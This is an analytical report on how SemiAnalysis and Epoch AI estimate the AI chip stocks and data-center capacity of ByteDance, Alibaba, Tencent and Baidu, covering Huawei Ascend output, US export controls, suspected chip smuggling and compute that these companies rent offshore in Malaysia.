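# Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis on the AI computing power of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu

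## Who Dylan Patel is, and how SemiAnalysis counts computing power

Dylan Patel is the founder, chief executive and chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that estimates how many AI chips factories produce, which companies buy them, and how much data-center power those companies have to run them. Its estimates cover most of the world's large technology companies, including four of China's biggest internet companies, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. These four train AI models and serve them to hundreds of millions of people, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted the chips they may buy. Investors, chip suppliers and the officials who write the restrictions want to know how much computing power the four have. None of the four companies publishes a count of its chips, and SemiAnalysis is one of the few firms that tries to estimate the number for each company.

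Patel came to the subject as a hobbyist. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* (2026), he described growing up in a motel that his parents ran, moderating online hardware forums from the age of 12, and working for two years as a quantitative analyst at a small risk firm. He started SemiAnalysis in 2020 as a blog under his own name, after someone he had argued with online exposed his anonymous account. According to the firm's profile of him, *Dylan Patel*, he worked alone at first; by 2026 he had a team of 90, including many engineers and many former hedge-fund staff. For several years he went to more than 40 conferences a year and asked engineers which companies supply which others and what their materials cost. Such information rarely appears in filings, and outsiders cannot retrace how he got it.

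### The business and its interests

SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter with free and paid posts. It also publishes free results from InferenceX, a daily benchmark of how fast different chips run current AI models. Its institutional products include two large datasets. The *Accelerator & HBM Model* covers the production and sale of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, and the *Datacenter Industry Model* covers data center buildings and electric power. Each dataset comes as an Excel workbook with an online dashboard, and neither dataset is included in a newsletter subscription. The firm markets them to chip and equipment suppliers, investors, and hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers at very large scale for themselves and for cloud customers. It also sells *Core Research*, a series of reports on industry trends and the stocks they affect, to intended buyers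 that include governments.

Most of SemiAnalysis's detail on Chinese companies is available only to paying subscribers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) covers Chinese chip output and Nvidia's shipments to China, mainly in its paid section. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives national totals and a few facts about ByteDance for free, but its tenant-by-tenant account of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei is behind the paywall.

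This business gives SemiAnalysis stakes in the industry it measures. Patel told Sequoia Capital that companies had donated more than $50 million of hardware for InferenceX. Oracle, which rents computing power to ByteDance, is one of the contributors. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I filed a notice with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, claiming exemptions that private investment funds use, as Pipeline Road reported in *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026).

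SemiAnalysis' compliance policies require staff to get approval for every personal trade and restrict their trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities. The firm does not issue buy or sell ratings or price targets. A supervisory analyst reviews research written for institutional investors before publication, but does not review the newsletter. The policies cover staff members' own accounts and do not mention a fund.

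Patel cites his treatment of Nvidia as evidence of his independence. The Information, in *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (2026), reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Patel on stage, and that Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's Rubin chips several days later. One note is weak evidence for or against his independence. A more practical worry about the Chinese estimates is that SemiAnalysis has a strong commercial incentive to lead with striking numbers in a free article that advertises a paid dataset, and most readers will never see the calculations behind them.

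Patel's name on a SemiAnalysis report is weak evidence that he made its estimates. The firm listed twelve newsletter posts between 5 October and 12 November 2026. All of them named Patel and at least one other author, and he was listed first on only one. A number in a co-signed report or a dataset is therefore best attributed to the firm. What Patel says in an interview is his own claim, even when he draws on the firm's data.

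### The four companies and what they disclose

ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and uses AI computing to choose what each user sees. It also runs the video generator Seedance and the chatbot Doubao, which has 345 million monthly users by Everlyn and colleagues' count. ByteDance is private and files no public accounts, so analysts have to look at the companies it deals with. One of these is probably Cambricon, a listed Chinese chip designer, which disclosed that a single unnamed customer brought in 79.1% of its 2024 revenue. According to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes open data on AI, observers widely believe this customer is ByteDance. Epoch AI also notes separate reports that ByteDance bought about 20,000 of the roughly 25,000 chips made, a similar share. ByteDance rents nearly all of its data-center space in China, so SemiAnalysis also looks at its landlords.

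Alibaba runs online marketplaces and China's largest cloud business, and develops the Qwen family of AI models. It designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head. Alibaba also sells computing to outside customers, so Qwen's developers can't necessarily use every chip it owns.

Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business. It uses AI in advertising, develops the Hunyuan models and the Yuanbao assistant, and also has a cloud arm. Baidu runs a search engine and a robotaxi service and develops the Ernie models. Its chip unit, Kunlunxin, makes accelerators.

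Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are publicly listed and report capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings and servers. These totals do not separate AI chips from other spending. They also generally exclude the cost of renting chips from a foreign cloud company, which is an operating cost. A Chinese company can therefore add substantial computing power without raising its capex.

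### Two ways of counting

The first dataset follows chips from the factory to the buyer, and SemiAnalysis counts every product at both ends. At the factory end, analysts estimate how many silicon wafers a chip designer has ordered, how many working processors each wafer yields, and how much packaging capacity the designer has booked. They also estimate memory makers' planned output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The scarcest input limits how many processors can be finished. In an invented example, 1,000 wafers with 60 processors each would yield 30,000 working processors if half of the processors worked, but enough HBM for only 20,000 would lower the ceiling to that number. At the buyer's end, analysts track actual shipments by product and quarter, independently of that ceiling. They then reconcile the two figures and assign the chips to more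 than 60 buyers, including Chinese hyperscalers.

Assigning chips to companies is difficult because Nvidia sells much of its hardware through server makers and distributors, and the last known buyer may not be the final one. Epoch AI cites Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that allegedly ordered tens of thousands more chips from Nvidia than its data centers turned out to hold. A chip count would credit those chips to Megaspeed. If someone moved them to China, the count would be too high for Megaspeed and too low for China.

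An analyst can also count the same chip twice, for example by adding Oracle's stock to ByteDance's usable capacity if ByteDance rents GPUs that Oracle owns. Totals can also double depending on the definition of "GPU". When Huang once spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs, he meant three million packages, each containing two pieces of silicon.

The dataset also includes forecasts to 2030, which deserve less weight than its figures for the past. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026), an anonymous digest of industry research, reports that SemiAnalysis revised the forecasts on 13 November 2026, 11 days after the previous release. Estimates for 2026 barely changed, but projected spending for 2029 fell by 41%.

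The other dataset maps data centers one building at a time. Analysts find a site in land records and permits, then watch satellite images for grading, foundations and steel. They estimate how much power the finished building can use from the size of its generator yards and cooling plant, and use utility filings to see when electricity arrives. They then compare the site with chip shipments to judge whether anyone has filled it with chips. Patel told Sequoia Capital that they also weight each project by the developer's record, since many inexperienced developers fall behind schedule or fail.

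For China, Everlyn and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 facilities, totaling over 24 GW, with quarterly delivery dates to 2032. They identify tenants building by building where they can. For leading operators, they also use the operator's overall customer mix, which is weaker evidence. They plan to add AI capacity to the dataset but haven't yet, so the capacity it counts may be for AI accelerators or for ordinary servers that handle shopping and video.

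A building count can miss chips in small or unlisted sites and include empty halls as if they were working. It can also count capacity twice if both the landlord and the tenant report it, or if an analyst adds leases signed in one year to leases delivered in the next. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and does not make it public, so outsiders cannot test for these errors.

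Even a perfect count of either sort has to specify whether it covers the chips a company has bought, has installed or can use. Companies buy chips before they can install them, because the servers need buildings and power. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a US cloud company that discloses more than most, had about 781,000 H100-equivalents installed at the end of 2025 and owned about 852,000. The chips a company can use are different from both totals. ByteDance's include GPUs that it rents abroad, and Alibaba's exclude those its cloud customers have rented.

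### Dollars, chips, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Dollar figures are the easiest measure of computing power to find, but the hardest to interpret because prices change. Li Jia, in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析* (2026), a Chinese account of a panel at which Patel spoke, put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at about $40 billion in 2024 and over $60 billion by October 2026. Counting chips avoids this problem but doesn't account for differences in their speed.

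The H100-equivalent therefore expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing speed. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 about 512 trillion, so the Siyuan 590 counts as 0.26 of an H100. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, which can determine how much useful work a chip does. SemiAnalysis also estimates effective speed by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the share of that peak it reaches in training.

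Gigawatts measure the electricity available to the computing equipment, and how much computing power that electricity supports depends on the chips. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs about 1,472 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so one gigawatt can run about 680,000 of them. Nvidia's newer B200 needs about 2,080 watts, so a gigawatt can run only 480,000. But each B200 computes about 2.5 times as fast, so together they equal roughly 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects that it will have 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, which is 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt.

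This matters for China, where export rules have kept out the newest chips, so equal gigawatts there and in the United States do not mean equal computing power. A site's power capacity can also understate how much hardware it holds. Patel told Sequoia Capital that Google puts about 1.5 GW of hardware into a 1 GW site, because equipment typically draws only 60 to 70% of its rated power.

### A count that readers can check

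Epoch AI studies many of the same questions and publishes its code and most of its assumptions. To estimate Nvidia's chip sales, it takes data-center revenue from the company's accounts, splits it among chip models with the help of management's comments, and divides by an estimated price. If the price is wrong, the chip count will be too. Huang's statement that Nvidia had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China for $100 billion implies a price of $25,000 each. Epoch estimates from the accounts that the revenue was about $126 billion, which implies closer to $30,000. It reports the discrepancy and widens its ranges to allow for it. For data centers, Epoch counts cooling units and fans in satellite images and uses them to estimate the power of the computers they cool.

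Epoch's published method, however, treats Chinese buyers as a single block and leaves out computing power rented from cloud companies. It estimates smuggled Nvidia chips separately, at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, compared with a median estimate of 400,000 bought officially since 2022. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* reported Epoch's total for Chinese companies at the end of 2025 as 1.16 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled and offshore chips. The official Nvidia figure and Epoch's estimate of about 710,000 from Huawei add up to nearly all of that. Epoch's total can't be used to work out a figure for ByteDance, but SemiAnalysis has one that it sells.

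The two sources are also not fully independent. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, while Bernstein expected 350,000 and Bloomberg reported about 300,000. Epoch settled on about 600,000 because it judged SemiAnalysis's work more detailed and expert. Any agreement between Epoch and SemiAnalysis about Huawei therefore comes partly from Epoch's reliance on SemiAnalysis's estimate.

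### US rules on chip sales to China, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, changed the rules several times in these years. Nvidia responded by designing chips for the Chinese market, and sales of those chips are some of the clearest evidence analysts have of what China bought.

- October 2022: BIS required licences for chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links between chips. This stopped ordinary sales of the A100 and H100. Nvidia offered China the A800 and H800, with slower links.
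- October 2023: BIS dropped the test of link speed and relied on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The main threshold was 4,800, which ruled out the A800 and H800. BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they took delivery. Nvidia began shipping the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, in February 2024.
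- December 2024: BIS restricted sales of HBM to China, which Chinese chip designers need for their own accelerators.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind it.
- April 2025: The government required a licence for the H20, and sales stopped.
- August 2025: The Trump administration agreed to license the H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue.
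- December 2025: President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers and take 25%. Nvidia later received licences, but Epoch AI found that it had shipped none by the end of its January 2026 quarter. Since Nvidia sells the H200 all over the world, revenue from it will not reveal Chinese purchases as H20 revenue did.

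## Which chips the companies use inside China

Chinese designers now supply most of the new AI chips in China's data centers. The Taipei research firm TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers would have 21% of the country's AI server market in 2026, down from 34% in 2025, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026). Chinese suppliers would have 56%, and chips that the internet companies design themselves would have 23%. The brokerage Bernstein expected Huawei alone to have more than half the market and Nvidia about 8%, according to Huxiu's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026). The two forecasts probably define the market differently, since Bernstein's share for Huawei would leave little of TrendForce's 56% for Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers. Neither forecast includes figures for what individual companies bought.

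### Purchases by company

The best-known public figures for individual buyers come from Omdia, another research firm, which estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought roughly 230,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024. Fortune (2024) compared this with 485,000 for Microsoft and about 224,000 for Meta. On these figures, the two Chinese companies appeared to be Nvidia's largest customers after Microsoft.

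But Hopper chips range from the H100 down to the H20, and Omdia's count included the H20, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips*. The H20's TPP of 2,368 corresponds to 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about 15% of an H100's speed. If all 230,000 chips were H20s, each company bought the equivalent of about 34,000 H100s. This comparison understates the chips' usefulness for serving models to users, because the H20 has more memory than the H100.

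ByteDance's Chinese chip suppliers are better documented than those of the other three companies. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Cambricon's chips were especially popular with ByteDance, which fits the evidence from Cambricon's accounts. In June 2026, three reports in ten days linked ByteDance to another supplier, the Shanghai GPU designer Iluvatar CoreX. ServerNews, relaying a Reuters story in *ByteDance ведёт переговоры о покупке китайских ИИ-ускорителей Iluvatar CoreX и Baidu* (2026), reported that the two companies were in talks that would make Iluvatar ByteDance's third large domestic GPU supplier, after Huawei and Cambricon. Liu (2026) then reported that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar chips at a favorable price. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, described a plan to buy at least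 50,000 for inference, which means running finished models. These reports may all describe the same order, so adding their numbers together could count the same chips more than once.

ByteDance is also developing its own processor with the US chipmaker Qualcomm. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, described it as a CPU due in early 2027, while Udinmwen (2026), in *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely*, called it an AI accelerator. A CPU handles a server's general work, so it would not add to ByteDance's stock of accelerators.

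A stronger sign of ByteDance's ambitions is its reported plan to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year by 2030 on substrates, the layered boards on which chips are packaged. A company that only bought finished chips would normally leave substrates to its suppliers. Wang (2026) reported in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* that Huawei's chip arm and others were competing for the same scarce supply.

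ByteDance has also used Chinese chips for training, and completed pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on them, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026). Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Completing it on Chinese chips is more than SemiAnalysis expected of Chinese developers in 2025, when Patel and colleagues wrote that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot trained mainly on Nvidia chips and that this would not change soon. The Seed-OSS training doesn't show that ByteDance could train its best models the same way.

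Alibaba partly owns a possible memory supplier for T-Head's chips. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) reported in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that Alibaba Cloud owns nearly 4% of CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and is a major customer. TrendForce wrote that T-Head and Cambricon were reportedly testing CXMT's newest HBM for their processors.

Baidu's Kunlunxin may be selling chips to ByteDance, since the talks that ServerNews described also covered such a purchase. No public production count for T-Head or Kunlunxin is as detailed as the estimates for Huawei, but the supply of Chinese HBM gives a rough limit on their output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes 75% of CXMT's output in 2026, plus everything from a smaller maker, XMC, and that this is enough for about 240,000 chips. On the same assumptions, the rest of CXMT's output would be enough for only about 70,000 chips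 of that size, shared among T-Head, Kunlunxin, Cambricon and others. They can make more only if they have stocks of foreign memory or use a slower kind of memory.

Tencent's domestic suppliers are the hardest to identify. Huxiu wrote that China's large internet companies order from Huawei while supporting T-Head and Enflame, a smaller chip designer, but did not say which company buys from which supplier. Bloomberg's analysts thought more Huawei chips could ease shortages at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That suggests Tencent wants Huawei chips, but doesn't indicate the size of any order.

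### How many Ascends Huawei can make

How many chips Huawei can produce affects all four companies, and it is the topic on which SemiAnalysis has published the most of its calculations. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the 910B, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, mostly the faster 910C.

They argued that Huawei had enough processor dies to make many more Ascend chips. It had obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was also expanding. In their model, with unlimited high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 and more than 5 million in 2026.

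HBM limited Huawei's chip output because nearly all of it came from abroad. Patel and colleagues counted 13 million stacks that China had acquired, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 controls. A 910C needs eight 16 GB stacks for its 128 GB of memory, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. They expected the foreign stock to run out around the end of 2025, and CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 chips, the bottom of their published range of 250,000 to 300,000. They concluded that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 unless more memory was smuggled in.

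It appears to have risen instead. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM made in China | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

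Without smuggling, Huawei would still make about 1.27 million chips, so smuggling does not explain the difference. It accounts for the 80,000 chips in the last row and about 150,000 of the 910Cs. SemiAnalysis went wrong mainly on the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models or for serving them at large scale. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's input, which depends less on fast memory than writing the answer does.

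The forecast matches the table much better for chips with HBM. The table lists 750,000 of these, fewer than in 2025, and only about 520,000 if chips with smuggled memory are excluded. Of the chips that remain, 240,000 use Chinese HBM, close to what SemiAnalysis predicted. The other 280,000 use stockpiled HBM that SemiAnalysis expected to have run out.

Epoch's estimate of that remainder depends heavily on its assumptions. Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and lost a fifth of its chips in packaging. Huawei would then have used about 7.6 million stacks by the end of 2025, leaving 2.8 million. At eight stacks per chip, those could go into 350,000 chips, of which 280,000 would work. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead, the remainder would be enough for only about 150,000 working chips.

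The growth in computing power is also smaller than the number of chips suggests. By Epoch's figures, an Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, and a 910C is roughly 0.8 times as fast. Together, the 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s.

None of these numbers is a count of finished chips. Tom's Hardware reported the 750,000 950PRs as a production target, and the Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million Ascends, which Epoch cites in support, is what Huawei expected to ship. Epoch also takes its figures for CXMT's HBM capacity from SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates are not independent on Chinese HBM either.

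Reports from later in 2026 confirm that chips and memory remained scarce. In September, Peddie (2026) wrote in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei had admitted it could not keep up with demand. According to TrendForce, the price of Huawei's 950PR chip rose from around 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. Wang and colleagues estimated in June that only about a quarter of CXMT's HBM was usable, because 35% of the silicon passed its tests and 70% of that survived stacking and packaging. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that in November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without saying who made it.

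### The claim that 1.5 GW of restricted chips reached China

SemiAnalysis also believes that China holds a large number of Nvidia chips that US rules were supposed to keep out. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 GW. This figure, from the firm's paid dataset, excludes chips such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explained that SemiAnalysis consistently sees more GPUs leaving the countries that make them than it can find in data centers outside China. Some of the missing chips could be in warehouses or in data centers that SemiAnalysis has not found.

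Nanos and colleagues supported the claim with public trade records. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records the country where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it shipped the server to. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. The gap shows that many servers arrive indirectly, but the customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

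Nanos and colleagues cite the price as evidence that many of these are AI servers. They divided the value of the Indonesian and Malaysian shipments by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000, higher than for servers going to the United States. Epoch AI puts the price of an Nvidia B300 chip at roughly $40,000, so the eight in a typical AI server would cost about $320,000, not counting the rest of the machine. Rising memory prices made ordinary servers more expensive too, but they can hardly explain an average near $400,000, even though CXMT's average price more than quadrupled over three quarters by Wang and colleagues' figures.

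The trade records support a much smaller total than 1.5 GW. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in 2026. Even if all of these were AI servers, at $400,000 each that would be 27,500 servers with 220,000 GPUs, which would need about 0.44 GW at 2 kW per GPU. More than two-thirds of the 1.5 GW would have to come from earlier years or from shipments missing from these records. They think the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, but the evidence for that is in the paid dataset.

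The number of chips that 1.5 GW can run depends on how much power each one uses. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* based its maximum on 1 kW per chip. At 2 kW, close to Epoch's figure for a B200, 1.5 GW would run 750,000 chips. The total computing power also depends on the mix of chips. It would equal that of about 1 million H100s if the chips were all H100s, and about 1.8 million H100s if they were all B200s.

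Other reporting makes large-scale smuggling plausible but doesn't confirm the total. Bonifacic (2026), in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, reported that Bloomberg had traced the origins of a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips in a Chinese data center, but a rack holds only 72 GPUs. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cited two people who claimed that one set of deals had moved about 240,000 banned chips into China.

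Grunewald wrote that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. After auditing Megaspeed, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips in question. SemiAnalysis sees Nvidia's more recent conduct as evidence that it knows the risk. Nanos and colleagues cited a report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Nvidia could also have done this out of caution while US rules were changing.

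The 1.5 GW is a national total, so dividing it among ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would be wrong. Moonshot is one of the few AI developers that documents connect to restricted chips inside China. According to Grunewald, financing filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers there, but the company disputes the filings.

### Which chips the United States should sell

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues proposed that the United States allow sales of a better chip to China only when China can make large numbers of a chip competitive with the H20E, an H20 with extra memory. They wanted a complete ban on HBM sales alongside this rule. They therefore opposed the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip with half the performance of a B300 at half the price, because a Chinese buyer could buy twice as many.

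China's progress in 2026 makes Patel's rule harder to apply. The Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, more than three times the H20's 296 trillion, and Huawei is making it in large numbers. But the H20's main strength is its memory, and most of the 950s in Epoch's estimate have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The H200 has HBM and is about twice as fast as the 950, so it still seems too good to sell under the rule. The rule also depends on forecasts of Chinese production, and SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 was far too low.

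Nvidia wants to sell more chips, and argues that Chinese developers who can't buy them will write their software for Huawei's, giving Huawei the revenue and experience to catch up. Epoch AI describes how this could happen. Developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips would find faults in its software, and Huawei would fix them. This is already happening to some extent. Huxiu reported that in September 2026 DeepSeek released programming tools for Ascend chips that matched those it had published for Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues reply that China wanted its own chip industry before the export controls began, and will keep building one whatever Nvidia sells.

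The argument for selling China no AI chips is that it is short of computing power and every imported chip gives it more. One million H200s would provide more computing power than all the Ascend chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Patel and colleagues accept much of this argument. They wrote that even H20s would speed up Chinese model development, because the H20 is good at inference, and inference makes up most of the work in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by practicing tasks.

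For the next year or two, the evidence favors the opponents of large sales. Huawei already sells as many chips as it can make, at rising prices, so Nvidia's sales would mostly add to China's supply and take little business from Huawei. Nvidia's argument about software is more persuasive in the longer term, once Huawei has enough memory to meet demand.

So far the permission to sell H200s has made little difference. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have entered mainland China since December 2025, and that together they have less than 5% of the computing power of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Beijing and Washington both affect the number. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the Chinese government was pressing the country's large technology companies not to buy the H20.

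## Computing power rented in Malaysia and elsewhere

The H200 licences have put few Nvidia chips into China, but Chinese companies use many more abroad. They get this computing power in two ways. A company can lease space and electric power in a foreign data center from a landlord, who normally supplies no chips. It can also rent GPUs from a cloud company such as Oracle and use them remotely. Both often happen in the same building, because US rules make it hard for a Chinese tenant to fill a leased hall with its own Nvidia chips.

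The licence requirement for Chinese companies' purchases abroad also covers their foreign subsidiaries. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the May 2026 guidance in which BIS confirmed this. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore would therefore need a licence to order B200s for a hall in Malaysia, but it could lease the hall and use B200s there that belonged to someone else.

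This was possible because of how BIS interpreted its export regulations. It concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that they did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rules depended on where a chip was shipped and who owned it, not on who used it remotely. Lawyers still disagree about some past deals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls BIS's November 2026 claims about the legal status of these deals contestable.

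### ByteDance, Oracle and DayOne in Johor

SemiAnalysis's main public account of offshore computing is about Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) estimated that ByteDance was Oracle's largest GPU customer and wrote that the relationship had made Johor the world's second-largest AI hub.

DayOne, formerly GDS International, is the landlord for much of this computing power and can build a data center in less than 12 months. ByteDance was its largest customer by committed power and Oracle its second-largest. Oracle fills its space with GPUs and rents them out. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that it was "widely believed" that most of Oracle's GPUs in Southeast Asia served ByteDance. If so, most of the demand from DayOne's two main customers came from ByteDance, but an industry belief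 is much weaker evidence than a contract.

They expected the largest cluster that ByteDance and Oracle shared to reach 600 to 700 MW by mid-2026, and potentially 2 GW by 2028. If each B200 needs about 2,080 watts, as Epoch AI estimates, 650 MW would run roughly 310,000 B200s, which would have the computing power of about 780,000 H100s. That would be about two-thirds of the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimated for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025, not counting offshore chips. The cluster's computing power is probably lower than this, because it may include older GPUs and ordinary servers.

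It is unclear how much of the cluster was ready on time. Other landlords would almost certainly have had to supply part of it, since the same article forecast that DayOne would have only a little over 500 MW operating across all its sites by mid-2026. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, but that figure doesn't show which buildings were finished or who used them.

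A later SemiAnalysis forecast suggests that the wider expansion continued. In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues predicted that the capacity Chinese hyperscalers lease overseas would double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 GW. That implies nearly 2 GW in 2026, about a twelfth of the capacity they counted inside China. A Johor cluster of several hundred megawatts is plausible given that total, but the forecast doesn't confirm that one exists.

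The 4 GW excludes the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. In Johor, for example, the total would include a hall that ByteDance leases from DayOne but not one that Oracle leases, even if ByteDance used every GPU in it. Adding the rented GPUs to the 4 GW could count some capacity twice, because a cloud company may have installed some of them in halls that a Chinese company leases.

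### Aolani, Nscale and Megaspeed

Smaller cloud companies also serve Chinese customers. In one reported deal, Aolani was to provide ByteDance with 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. These would have the computing power of about 90,000 H100s and need about 75 MW, an eighth of the lower forecast for the Johor cluster. Another reported deal involves the cloud company Nscale in Norway.

Alibaba's best-documented supplier is Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose missing chips Nvidia investigated. Grunewald wrote that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China.

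It is less clear whether Megaspeed was independent of its customers. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. The loan makes it harder to tell a rental from a purchase through a third party, though it would not by itself make Alibaba the owner.

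In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia initially found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000. After visiting more warehouses, it said it had identified nearly all of them, but it did not say how many it found there. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, and two of these denied holding any of Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. The rentals to Alibaba are therefore much better established than the claim that Megaspeed moved chips into China.

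The evidence that Tencent uses offshore data centers comes mostly from reports about financing and spending. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relayed a Bloomberg report that banks had slowed financing for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. According to Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026), Reuters reported that the same companies were moving money away from Nvidia chips and computing services. Neither report shows how much computing power Tencent gets from offshore data centers. Baidu isn't listed with these companies in either report, but it may still rent computing power abroad.

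### Should the United States allow remote access?

Patel thinks the United States gains from renting chips to Chinese companies. On 12 November 2026, a week before new restrictions took effect, he and his colleagues argued that American companies earn the profits, and that the United States can monitor what Chinese labs do and could cut off their access almost instantly. They also thought renting makes China slightly less motivated to use its own chips.

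They also argued that Chinese labs publish models and software that many US startups rely on, and that the labs would have less to share if they lost access to GPUs. They added that US chip companies depend on Chinese suppliers and on engineers in China who write some of the software for their GPUs, and that restrictions could put both at risk.

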